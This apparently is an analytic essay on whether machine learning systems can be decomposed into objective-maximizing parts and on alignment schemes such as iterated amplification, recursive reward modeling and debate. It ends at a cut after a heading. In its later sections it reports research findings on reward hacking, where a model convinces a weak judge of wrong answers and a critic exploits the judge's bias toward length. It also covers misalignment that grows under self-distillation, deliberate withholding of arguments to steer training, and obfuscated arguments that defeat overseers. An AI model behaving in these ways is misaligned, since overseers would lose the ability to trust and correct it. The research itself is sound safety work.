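# Which machine learning systems can be broken down into objective-maximizing parts

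## What it means for a system to maximize an objective

In machine learning, an objective is a function that scores outcomes or behaviour, with higher (or lower) scores being better. Engineers build most machine learning systems by choosing an objective and training a model to improve its score. It is natural to describe the finished system as a maximizer, meaning a system that selects its outputs because they score highest on some objective, and to describe a large system as a set of parts that each maximize something. Some proposals for aligning AI (getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend) rely on this description. They build a system from reward-maximizing components, and their argument is that the whole is safe because each component is.

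The phrase "maximizes an objective" describes a robot controller that solves an explicit optimization problem many times a second better than it describes a neural network that has learned to continue text. To judge how well it fits a system, we need to know what "the objective" refers to, and researchers use that term for at least four different things.

### One learner, four objectives

Reinforcement learning shows the differences most plainly. An agent, here just a program that acts, deals with an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. During training it also receives a reward, a number for what it did. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the usual definitions. The return of a run is the sum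 of its rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, written J, is the return that it earns on average.

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which by default is at the far right. The designers want an agent that gets the coin wherever it is. When people speak of a system's objective, they often mean what its designers want, but this intention doesn't appear anywhere in the code.

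The reward, unlike the designer's wish, appears in the code. In the set-up of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, which matches the wish closely. Rewards often match less well. Skalse and colleagues imagine an owner who cares equally about three rooms but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. Outside reinforcement learning, the objective is usually a loss, a number that measures error, so lower is better. A text predictor, for instance, has a high loss when it gave a low probability to the words that came next.

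Another candidate for "the objective" is the function, if there is one, that the update rule climbs as training changes the network's parameters, θ. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step in that direction, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the size of the step. With a loss, the steps go in the opposite direction. The policy gradient theorem gives a formula for the direction that a program can estimate from sampled play, without working out how a change of θ alters the states the agent visits. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this theorem as the basis of all policy gradient algorithms.

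Programmers often use a formula that differs slightly from the gradient of the discounted return, J. The exact gradient weights the correction for step t by γᵗ, while a common variant drops that weight but still discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the exact gradient gives a correction at step 200 about 13% of the weight of one at the start, while the variant gives them equal weight. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) examines whether the variant is the gradient of any function, because a rule can assign a direction to every setting of the parameters without being a gradient.

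Finally, a system's objective can mean what the trained system pursues when it runs. When experimenters moved the coin to random places, the CoinRun agent competently ran to the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that the agent typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle. This is an example of what Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward that the designers supply and the reward that an ideal observer would infer from what the agent does. The gap can open even when the supplied reward is correct, for instance because the agent explored too little or training stalled.

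*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail on unfamiliar inputs. It can become incompetent, or it can competently pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys collected far more keys than it needed when placed in new levels. If a policy plans with a learned model of the world and a learned, systematically biased model of reward, improving its world model may make its behaviour worse, because it will plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

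But "pursues" may be too strong a word for the CoinRun agent. A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps and compared it with a baseline that chooses randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and it may have gained that margin just by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. This result doesn't show whether the network has a goal at the end of the level or only a habit of going right.

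### Why "it maximizes something" is empty

Every agent maximizes some objective, so showing that a particular agent does so cannot settle that question. For any deterministic policy π, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can define a reward of +1 for the action π takes and −1 for any other. Under this reward, π earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1−γ). No policy can earn more, so π is optimal. The argument assumes nothing else about π, so it works equally well for a chess champion, a player who loses on purpose and a script that always presses the left button.

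Skalse and colleagues prove a version that also covers policies with random choices, using a reward of 0 for any action that the policy sometimes takes and −1 for the rest. Leike and colleagues use a similar construction, in which an agent gets a reward if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. This was enough for their purpose, because they needed to show only that some reward function for aligned behaviour exists, and they went on to ask whether a model could represent or learn it. Such a function is a trivial objective. It is circular as an explanation of behaviour, because whoever writes it down must already know what the system does and so learns nothing from it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes a similar point about coherence arguments, which try to infer how advanced agents will act from the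 consistency of their preferences. For any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history highest.

A natural reply is to demand the simplest account of the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this does not work. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Among the pairs that fit are some absurd ones:

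- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with the trivial objective for π;
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of the trivial objective.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than π itself, and the absurd pairs are hardly longer. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward also turns a sensible account into one of almost the same length with the opposite reward. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants R from someone who wants −R but systematically acts against it. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows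 π completely. The proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, but only a contrived language would avoid the result. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone cannot supply.

An engineer can sometimes point to the line of code in a machine that performs a search and to the function it searches over, whereas no one can look inside a person and identify the part that plans. This advantage mostly disappears for large trained networks.

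### When a decomposition is informative

A decomposition explains what a system does by describing it as a set of parts, each with its own objective. It must meet three conditions to be useful.

One must be able to state each objective without referring to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A cost function that engineers wrote into a planner meets this requirement. When behaviour is the only evidence, restricting which objectives are allowed partly meets it. *A simple toy coherence theorem* allows values only over the final state and sets every earlier reward to zero, and its conclusion would be trivial without that restriction. Restricting objectives to states is also useful in numerical measures of goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), policies that act nearly at random do not count as directed at any utility function over states.

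The objective must also predict what the system does in situations that weren't used to identify it. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are the same reward function on the default levels, so watching the agent there can't favour one over the other, but moving the coin distinguishes them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recounts how psychologists have long used the same test on animals. They move the water in a maze, and if a rat soon stops running to the old spot, they credit it with a goal and not just a habit. The result can change with details of training even when the reward stays the same. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

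Finally, the objectives of the parts, together with the way the parts combine, must account for the whole. This condition often fails, though it is easy to assume that it holds. Abel and Ho picture a rat that in one situation has the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat follows the average of the best paths for each goal, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If it instead combines the goals first and then finds the best path, it collects all three. Merging two optimal behaviours therefore need not produce the best behaviour for the merged goal, so it matters whether a system adds up its scores before it searches or blends the outputs of separate searches.

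The objective does not need to be numerically unique. The best behaviour stays the same if every reward is doubled, or if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of states. Abel and Ho explain the subtracted term with the example of a runner training for a marathon. If the runner gets a bonus for each improvement on yesterday's time and no penalty for getting slower, the best strategy is to alternate between getting faster and getting slower forever. Subtracting Φ(s) supplies the missing penalty. Rewards that differ only in these ways express the same objective. The ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong found is more serious, because accounts that fit a system equally well imply that it is pursuing different outcomes.

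### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a single number per step is enough to express any goal that someone might want a system to have, which is a separate question from whether a given system has an objective. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a reward.

The trivial objective makes any policy optimal, but this does not prove him right, because an objective also ranks the other policies, and rewards cannot produce every ranking. Skalse and colleagues showed this in a toy world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only half of the possible strict rankings of those four. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that goes further. In any finite environment, there is a way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable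 ones that no reward depending only on the latest state can reproduce.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. The hypothesis is then that the expected discounted sum of some reward ranks policies just as the goal does. The reward must depend only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor may vary with them. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

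Completeness requires an agent to judge, for every pair of options, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Someone violates it if they cannot rank an outcome with more justice against one with more mercy, but don't regard the two as equally good either.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If a person prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple, we can't assign numbers to the three foods so that the preferred food always has the higher number.

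Independence concerns gambles. If A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and some third thing C must be at least as good as the same flip between B and C. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, motivate it by supposing that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it came up C, the choice makes no difference, and if it did not, A is the one to have. Goals with a budget nevertheless break the axiom. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe an animal that gathers food while it keeps its risk within what it can survive. Put illustrative numbers on it, with an expected risk of at most 1:

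| Option | Food | Risk | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage cautiously | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Forage boldly | 6 | 2 | no |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Coin flip: cautious or burrow | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Coin flip: bold or burrow | 3 | 1 | yes |

Caution beats boldness outright, because boldness breaks the budget. Mix each with an even chance of staying in the burrow, and boldness wins.

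Continuity requires a break-even point. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Consider an automated taxi whose designer puts safety absolutely first. Arriving on time is better than arriving late, and arriving late is better than crashing, but this designer would turn down any gamble with a chance of a crash, however small, in favour of certain lateness. No odds make the two equal. (Held strictly, the preference would also keep the taxi in the garage.)

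The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, is what allows the reward to ignore the past. Put the same step in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. It may not reverse. A designer who wants a patrol robot to use a different door on each of its two rounds, no matter which comes first, breaks this axiom: after the left door the right one is better, and after the right door the left. With only the first four axioms there is still a utility for each complete history, but a reward that reproduces it may need a memory of everything that has happened. With the fifth, the utility u builds up step by step. If t is a step and h is the history that follows, then

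u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r is unique except for its scale. Violations of this axiom are often the easiest to repair. Let the robot's state include a record of which door it used, and an ordinary reward will do.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the histories they produce, which adds a restriction that is not in the axioms. Two policies that produce the same histories count as equally good, even if they would act differently in a state that neither ever reaches. A designer therefore cannot use this kind of reward to express a preference about what a system would do in circumstances that never arise.

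The theorem also doesn't show that a trained system will maximize the reward it was trained on. A preference for an agent that fetches the coin can satisfy all five axioms, and a reward of 10 for the coin expresses that preference, but the trained agent still ran past the coin.

### Goals that resist ranking

The best-known philosophical objection to the hypothesis concerns completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that some values, perhaps including happiness and justice, are incomparable, and that some experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. In Chang's illustration, a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. If the same is true of goals, then writing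 down a reward function implicitly excludes every goal of this sort. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to recognize what they give up by using rewards and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals, but they do not want the field to abandon rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon argue from biology that completeness fails for the ultimate goal of living things, which is to persist, because evolution fills niches with organisms that no single scale can rank. This inference is weak because completeness is a requirement on one agent's preferences, and the lack of a common ranking for grass and grasshoppers does not show that a grasshopper's own preferences are incomplete. They do concede that having many drives is no obstacle in itself, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, which critics of scalar reward sometimes miss.

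Completeness permits ties, but this helps a defender of the hypothesis less than it seems to, because Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all. If two options are tied, slightly improving one should make it the preferred option, but for the beach and the breakfast it may well not.

A better reply starts from the designer. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences held by the person who builds the agent rather than by the agent itself. That person is building it for some use, which supplies the respect in which Chang's stick and ball can be compared. The system will also have to do something when justice and mercy conflict, so whoever deploys it has accepted some trade-off, stated or not. On this reply, however, the reward records a decision the designer made for the occasion, whereas under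 Sutton's hypothesis it seemed to be a faithful translation of a goal that already existed.

The defender has a weaker reply to budgets, which is to subtract a penalty for risk from the food and let the forager maximize the result. With a penalty of 3 per unit of risk, bold foraging and staying in the burrow both score 0, and cautious foraging scores −1. The coin flip between boldness and the burrow, which was the best strategy within the budget, also scores 0, but it ties with foraging boldly every time, which breaks the budget. No other penalty does better, because a reward maximized in expectation always has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, and here every fixed choice is either over the budget or worse than the coin flip. The defender can still say that the budget only approximates a trade-off between food and danger. That is surely true of some budgets, but it is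 harder to believe when exceeding the limit would kill the animal or, for an engineer, break the law.

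## Alignment proposals built from reward-maximizing parts

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano outlined a way to build a safe AI system out of parts that each learn from a reward. His scheme covers model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns directly what to do, without using a model of its surroundings to plan. The aim is for every part to be benign, his informal word for an agent that isn't trying to do anything its overseer would object to, even if it is bad at its job. Christiano had already described one implementation, ALBA, and the general approach later became known as iterated amplification. Recursive reward modeling and debate, both from 2018, are based on the same central hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves with help from other AI systems.

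### A loop of overseers and agents

The scheme starts with a trustworthy but slow overseer, H, such as a human expert. H's judgments define a reward function, and reinforcement learning trains an agent, A, to score well on it. A is fast but weaker than H. Roughly, A can do a task if H can do it and the learning algorithm can learn it. Repeating this step alone would produce weaker and weaker agents.

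Christiano therefore adds a step called capability amplification. H gets an hour to think about a question and may consult A thousands of times. The combination, written Hᴬ, should make much better decisions than A but takes thousands of times more computation to run. Hᴬ is too slow to be the finished product, so it becomes the next overseer, and its judgments train a new agent, A⁺, which is as fast as A and more capable. H then works with many copies of A⁺, and the cycle repeats. Suppose H is an editor and A has learned to check a single citation. With thousands of calls to A, the editor can judge a whole book in an hour, and those judgments can train A⁺ to check books by itself.

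The argument that all these agents are benign is an induction:

- H is benign at the start.
- If an overseer is benign, and reward learning and robustness work, the agent that it trains is benign.
- If an agent is benign, and amplification works, H together with many copies of that agent is benign.

Robustness here means the agent stays benign on inputs unlike those in training, even if it becomes incompetent on them. Christiano called robustness the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He had not formalized the induction and did not know whether anyone could, but he thought the basic strategy might have as much as a 50% chance of eventually working.

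Reward maximization matters in the step from overseer to agent. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a 2018 account that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes the agent as optimizing for short-term approval, something like the rating from 1 to 5 that the overseer would give each action. If the overseer is benign and the agent optimizes only for a high rating, the agent has no reason to do anything the overseer would object to. The induction requires only that the agent have no objectionable aims, which could be true of an agent that maximizes nothing. But the main reason to expect agents to lack such aims is that training rewards approval, so the argument depends heavily on whether trained agents pursue what training rewards. As a check, the overseer occasionally examines an agent's reasons in great depth and severely punishes any sign of subversion. This should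 be possible because each new agent is weaker than the amplified overseer that trains it.

Amplification can introduce misalignment, because a group of helpful agents can do something that nobody wants. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting each view three times. How to amplify agents without introducing this kind of misalignment was still an open question in Christiano's programme.

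Critics also doubted that "aligned" can be defined without reference to an agent's capability. A reward function might match human interests in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people thought to test. Every agent in the chain could agree with its overseer about this reward until one was powerful enough to push the world into untested circumstances and maximize the reward there, even though no single round had gone wrong. Christiano replied that benignness concerns what an agent is trying to do. An agent has already stopped trying to help people if it chooses a reward for its successor that they would clearly see is against their interests. A learned system could still generalize badly to new situations, which he accepted as a key problem but regarded as one of robustness. His reply preserves the concept of a benign agent, but makes the induction depend even more on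 robustness, the ingredient he was least sure of.

Researchers have since built something close to the capability half of the loop. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model passes sub-problems to further language model calls. The researchers recorded a large model working this way, filtered the records, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The smaller model improved substantially. The filter was designed to improve performance, so the result supports amplification as a way to gain capability but does not test the induction over benign agents.

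### Performance and cost

Christiano also wanted the final agent to be as capable as anything the same learning algorithms could produce without safety measures, a standard he later called the "unaligned benchmark". His argument needs three conditions. First, for every level of capability below the maximum, amplification must be able to lift some agent from below that level to above it. Second, amplifying a more capable agent must never produce a less capable overseer than amplifying a weaker agent would. Third, training must produce an agent at least as capable as the overseer or the learning algorithm, whichever is weaker.

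Suppose the agents' capability levelled off at some ceiling below what the learning algorithm can reach. By the condition on amplification, amplifying an agent at some level below that ceiling would produce an overseer above it. The sequence of agents must eventually pass that level, and training would then preserve the gain from amplification, so the sequence can't have levelled off at the ceiling. This argument is convincing if capability is a single scale. Christiano thought of capability as only partly ordered, since each of two agents may be better than the other at something, and he called the whole notion a "leaky abstraction".

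The extra cost of the scheme is roughly

slowdown from safer training + (overseer calls per agent call) × (cost of an overseer call relative to an agent call)

Christiano said he would be happy with an overhead such as 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%, where the overseer judges one action in ten thousand and uses a thousand times as many resources as the agent. If it had to judge one action in a hundred, the overhead would be 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1010%, and training would take about eleven times as many resources as the unsafe version. The scheme is therefore practical only if the overseer can guide the agent by judging a very small fraction of its actions.

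Training a series of agents also adds training time, though not necessarily much. If each agent takes 20% as long to train as its successor, all the earlier ones together add 25% to the final agent's training time. A developer could instead keep a single agent that learns from the overseer while assisting it. Christiano expected this version to be more practical but riskier, because the agent could manipulate the reward function into rewarding further manipulation. To reduce this risk, H could sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an old copy of the agent, but both remedies partly bring back the separate rounds of training.

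### How errors compound

An induction in mathematics can run for any number of steps because each step is certain. If each round of training keeps the agent benign with probability 0.99, and nothing repairs a failure, the probability that the agent is still benign after fifty rounds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To have 99% confidence after fifty rounds, a developer would need a success probability of about 0.9998 per round. Christiano noted that errors might grow this way, in which case the claim about amplification would have to be stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a similar chain, where each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. The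 best number of steps depends on how quickly overseers and the systems they oversee improve with general ability.

The calculation changes if later rounds can repair earlier failures. If each round still breaks the property 1% of the time but restores it 9% of the time once lost, the probability of being benign never falls below 0.9, however many rounds there are. Christiano's hope for repair rests on corrigibility, which the FAQ describes as something like being aligned and also extremely cautious about whether one is aligned. A corrigible agent would check with its overseer when unsure and would want to become more corrigible, so small distortions would shrink. The FAQ presents this as a strong intuition of Christiano's and accepts that it may be wrong.

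He also wanted to make groups of agents more reliable than their members. If each of five agents is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. But copies of one network are likely to make the same mistakes.

Experiments on models that learn from their own outputs give some evidence about whether errors grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or misanthropy and trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started from the original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials with synthetic documents, it grew in only 12. Traits reliably grew stronger when each generation inherited the weights of the last and was trained to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's.

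Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, also carried the weights over from one round of training to the next. In each round, they trained the model to answer without a cue as it would have answered with a harmless cue in its prompt, such as a word of praise. At first, the model safely answered or refused a small set of harmful requests, but over the rounds it complied with more and more harmful requests, including ones it had never seen. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect, but specially selected ones did.

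Neither experiment included an amplified overseer to catch the drift, so neither refutes Christiano's inductive argument. But both are evidence against assuming that a safe model trained on safe outputs will stay safe. They also suggest that the single-agent version of his scheme, which takes less compute and in which weights carry over, most needs an overseer.

### Recursive reward modeling

In reward modeling, a user's feedback trains a model of what the user wants, and an agent learns to maximize the reward this model gives. Leike and colleagues proposed applying reward modeling recursively. The user trains the first agent directly, then uses each agent to help evaluate the next. For example, to train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the user could rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each assistant maximizes a learned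 reward for its own narrower task, as the writing agent does for the novel.

This requires that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that evaluating results is easier than producing them. The user must also divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies existing books, training may push the novelist toward or away from copying. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. They wrote that an argument by induction would extend alignment to the whole hierarchy if reward modeling produces aligned agents and developers can bound the accumulation of errors. Christiano's scheme has the same condition. Leike and colleagues' argument also requires closing the reward-result gap that CoinRun illustrated.

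Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation keeps getting easier at higher levels of critique. Some people answered exam questions, others compared pairs of answers and wrote critiques, and others compared pairs of critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Much of this gain came from the extra work, because a majority vote among answers reached 82% with about the same total effort. On an English test, critiques of critiques were barely more accurate than a vote among critiques that took equal effort (60.9% against 60.8%).

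When people judged AI models' work on questions that most of the people could not answer themselves, accuracy stopped improving sooner. On math questions answered by the larger model, human accuracy was 44% unaided, 69% when comparing the model's answers, 70% when comparing its critiques of those answers, and 66% when comparing critiques of those critiques. The models were also weak at higher-order critique. A hierarchy of evaluators can therefore help a good deal at the first level, but these results give little reason to expect that adding levels indefinitely will keep helping.

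### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other. Both answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximizes its own probability of winning. Unlike the agents in Christiano's loop, a debater need not be benign. The competition makes the answer safe, provided that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Irving et al., 2018).

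One example shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could never work out alone. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

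In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can verify. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's proof can settle problems in NP, which have short proofs. If both debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The guarantee depends on good play because the judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if each debater would have chosen a better path had one existed. Suppose one of the counts Alice claims is false. If Bob identifies the false half with probability 0.99 each time, he traces the error to the end only about 74% of the time. If he has to guess each time, his chance is about one in a billion, even if he is sure there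 is an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into sub-questions so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments without anyone trying to produce it.

One response, the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), guarantees that the debater with the correct answer can win even with limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the debaters then have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check, which gives up much of what makes debate attractive. In its own protocol, Bob only assigns a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can find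 the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Bob gives low probabilities, Alice can't show that they are unreasonable, and she loses. Even with a correct answer, Alice can win only if she finds a stable argument for it, meaning one that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn. A July 2026 revision corrected an error about stability in the main theorem.

This guarantee for Bob holds on average over questions, and his winning strategy depends on what Alice does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations for the same class of problems. Suppose that a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her list and catches her with probability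 at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had relied on 50 papers out of 99, Bob could win just by pointing out that a single error would reverse the result. When every level of an argument is as robust as the first example, Bob catches a false claim five levels deep with probability at least 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand. Repeating the debate a few thousand times makes detection very likely, whereas checking 99 papers at each of five levels would take about 9.5 billion checks.

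Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it does best whatever the other player does, so Bob no longer needs to anticipate a clever opponent. But training must still lead him to follow this strategy, and the human answers at the bottom of the tree must be correct. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions a different assumption, that the AI's main advantage is computing power. If its advantage is that it has learned facts no human knows, breaking up an argument may never reach a claim the judge can check, and the theory would need to be about learning instead.

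A proof about the best strategy also doesn't show that training finds it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. Training must have come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. A model could prevent this by deliberately never trying certain arguments, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet knows how to rule that out reliably, and Buhl and colleagues concluded that a strong safety argument of this kind was not yet possible.

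Training experiments show what can happen before debate reaches equilibrium. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with a reward based on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these. But this worked only when the critic had a word limit. In earlier runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The critic was doing what it was rewarded for, and Kenton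 and colleagues think that debate training probably ends this way by default.

The quality of the judge matters as much as that of the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy on two-way choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. An exchange with a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting. In the same setting, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

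### Parts outside the schemes

Christiano stated that his scheme applies only to components that learn end-to-end, meaning that training shapes the whole path from input to output. Developers would need separate safe versions of every other technique in their systems, and he named model-based reinforcement learning with extensive planning as a likely obstacle. An induction over trained agents cannot cover a search procedure that a programmer wrote, because no overseer trained it.

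*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a simple system that chooses which advertisement to show. It lists the possible actions, removes the illegal ones, predicts the profit from each of the rest and takes the most profitable. The filter that removes illegal actions is an expert system, a set of rules that programmers wrote after consulting lawyers. The filter doesn't maximize anything, but the system depends on it to obey the law. Auditors can read its rules, which they can't do with a neural network. But if the filter misses an illegal action, the profit maximizer will choose that action whenever its predicted profit is highest, so the system's safety depends on how the two parts interact.

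In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Jessica Taylor objected more broadly that ALBA can match only the part of a rival system's ability that comes from learning through feedback. That part includes object recognition, where feedback is available, but not philosophy, where the person giving feedback needs some other way of reasoning. Taylor described three kinds of powerful AI that would fall outside ALBA's reach: one organized like a human brain, whose intelligence no one has explained as learning; one that evolved in a single large world that can't efficiently be split into smaller ones; and one that reasons by explicit methods, such as search or logic, that people understand well enough to program. Anyone with such a system could outcompete ALBA's users. Taylor also objected that amplification, a part of ALBA itself, depends on human deliberation, which is not the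 kind of learning ALBA can align.

Christiano agreed that learning is not the only source of AI's power, but gave three reasons to start with it. Learning was already the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it more urgent and easier to study. It also posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. Finally, when he tried to analyse evolution, brain-inspired designs or explicit reasoning, he got stuck on the learning part.

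Christiano has been right so far about which ingredient would dominate. The strongest systems today are large trained networks, and none of the leading ones evolved in a single large world or came from programming an explicit theory of reasoning. Learning also now covers some of what Taylor placed outside it. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning shapes that reasoning too. Christiano's claim that learning is more dangerous is harder to judge. Reward hacking and the drift under self-training are failures of learned parts, and rules that auditors can read do seem safer individually. But a powerful planner can also exploit errors in whatever scores its plans.

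Taylor's distinction between tasks with and without feedback has held up better than the predictions about rival systems. Li and colleagues attribute much of recent progress to rewards that a computer can check, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and software tests, and note that these rewards get harder to design as tasks become broader and more subjective. Christiano replied with reasons for working on trained agents first, but he did not extend the scheme to planners. A system that combines trained agents with a programmed search still needs a separate argument.

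## Training rules that do not follow any objective

Christiano's scheme needs reinforcement learning to push an agent towards whatever its overseer rewards. People usually expect this because they assume training follows the gradient of the expected return, so that every small step raises it. But many popular implementations use an update that differs from that gradient, and in some environments the update is not the gradient of any function. Training two networks against each other can also produce a combined update that is not the gradient of any function, even when each network follows its own gradient exactly.

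### The cross-derivative test

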